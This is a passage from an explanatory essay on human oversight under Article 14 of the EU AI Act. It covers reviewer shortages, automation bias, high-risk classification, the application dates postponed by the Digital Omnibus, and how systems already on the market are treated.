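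Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only for the two-person check. It sets no maximum caseload, no minimum time per case, and no rule for questions that nobody answers. A regulator could argue that a panel which settles six questions out of 100 isn't overseeing the system "effectively", but the company could reply that its panel can stop the system at any moment, which is one of the article's requirements.

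Article 14 also deals mainly with how the provider designs the system, but a shortage of reviewers usually arises at the organisation that uses it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of this bias is hard to enforce. Evidence from hospitals supports the point about context. Doctors who dismiss hundreds of useless alerts already know that most alerts are useless, and a reminder to pay attention wouldn't give them more time or better alerts.

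A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a person make the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). An agent that manages a private estate probably falls outside both groups, but one that helps a judge decide a dispute over an estate may fall within the first.

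Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a recruitment system with a referral scheme in November 2027 and keep it outside Article 14 for years. Whether it could keep retraining the system on its reviewers' approvals during that time would depend on what counts as a significant change.
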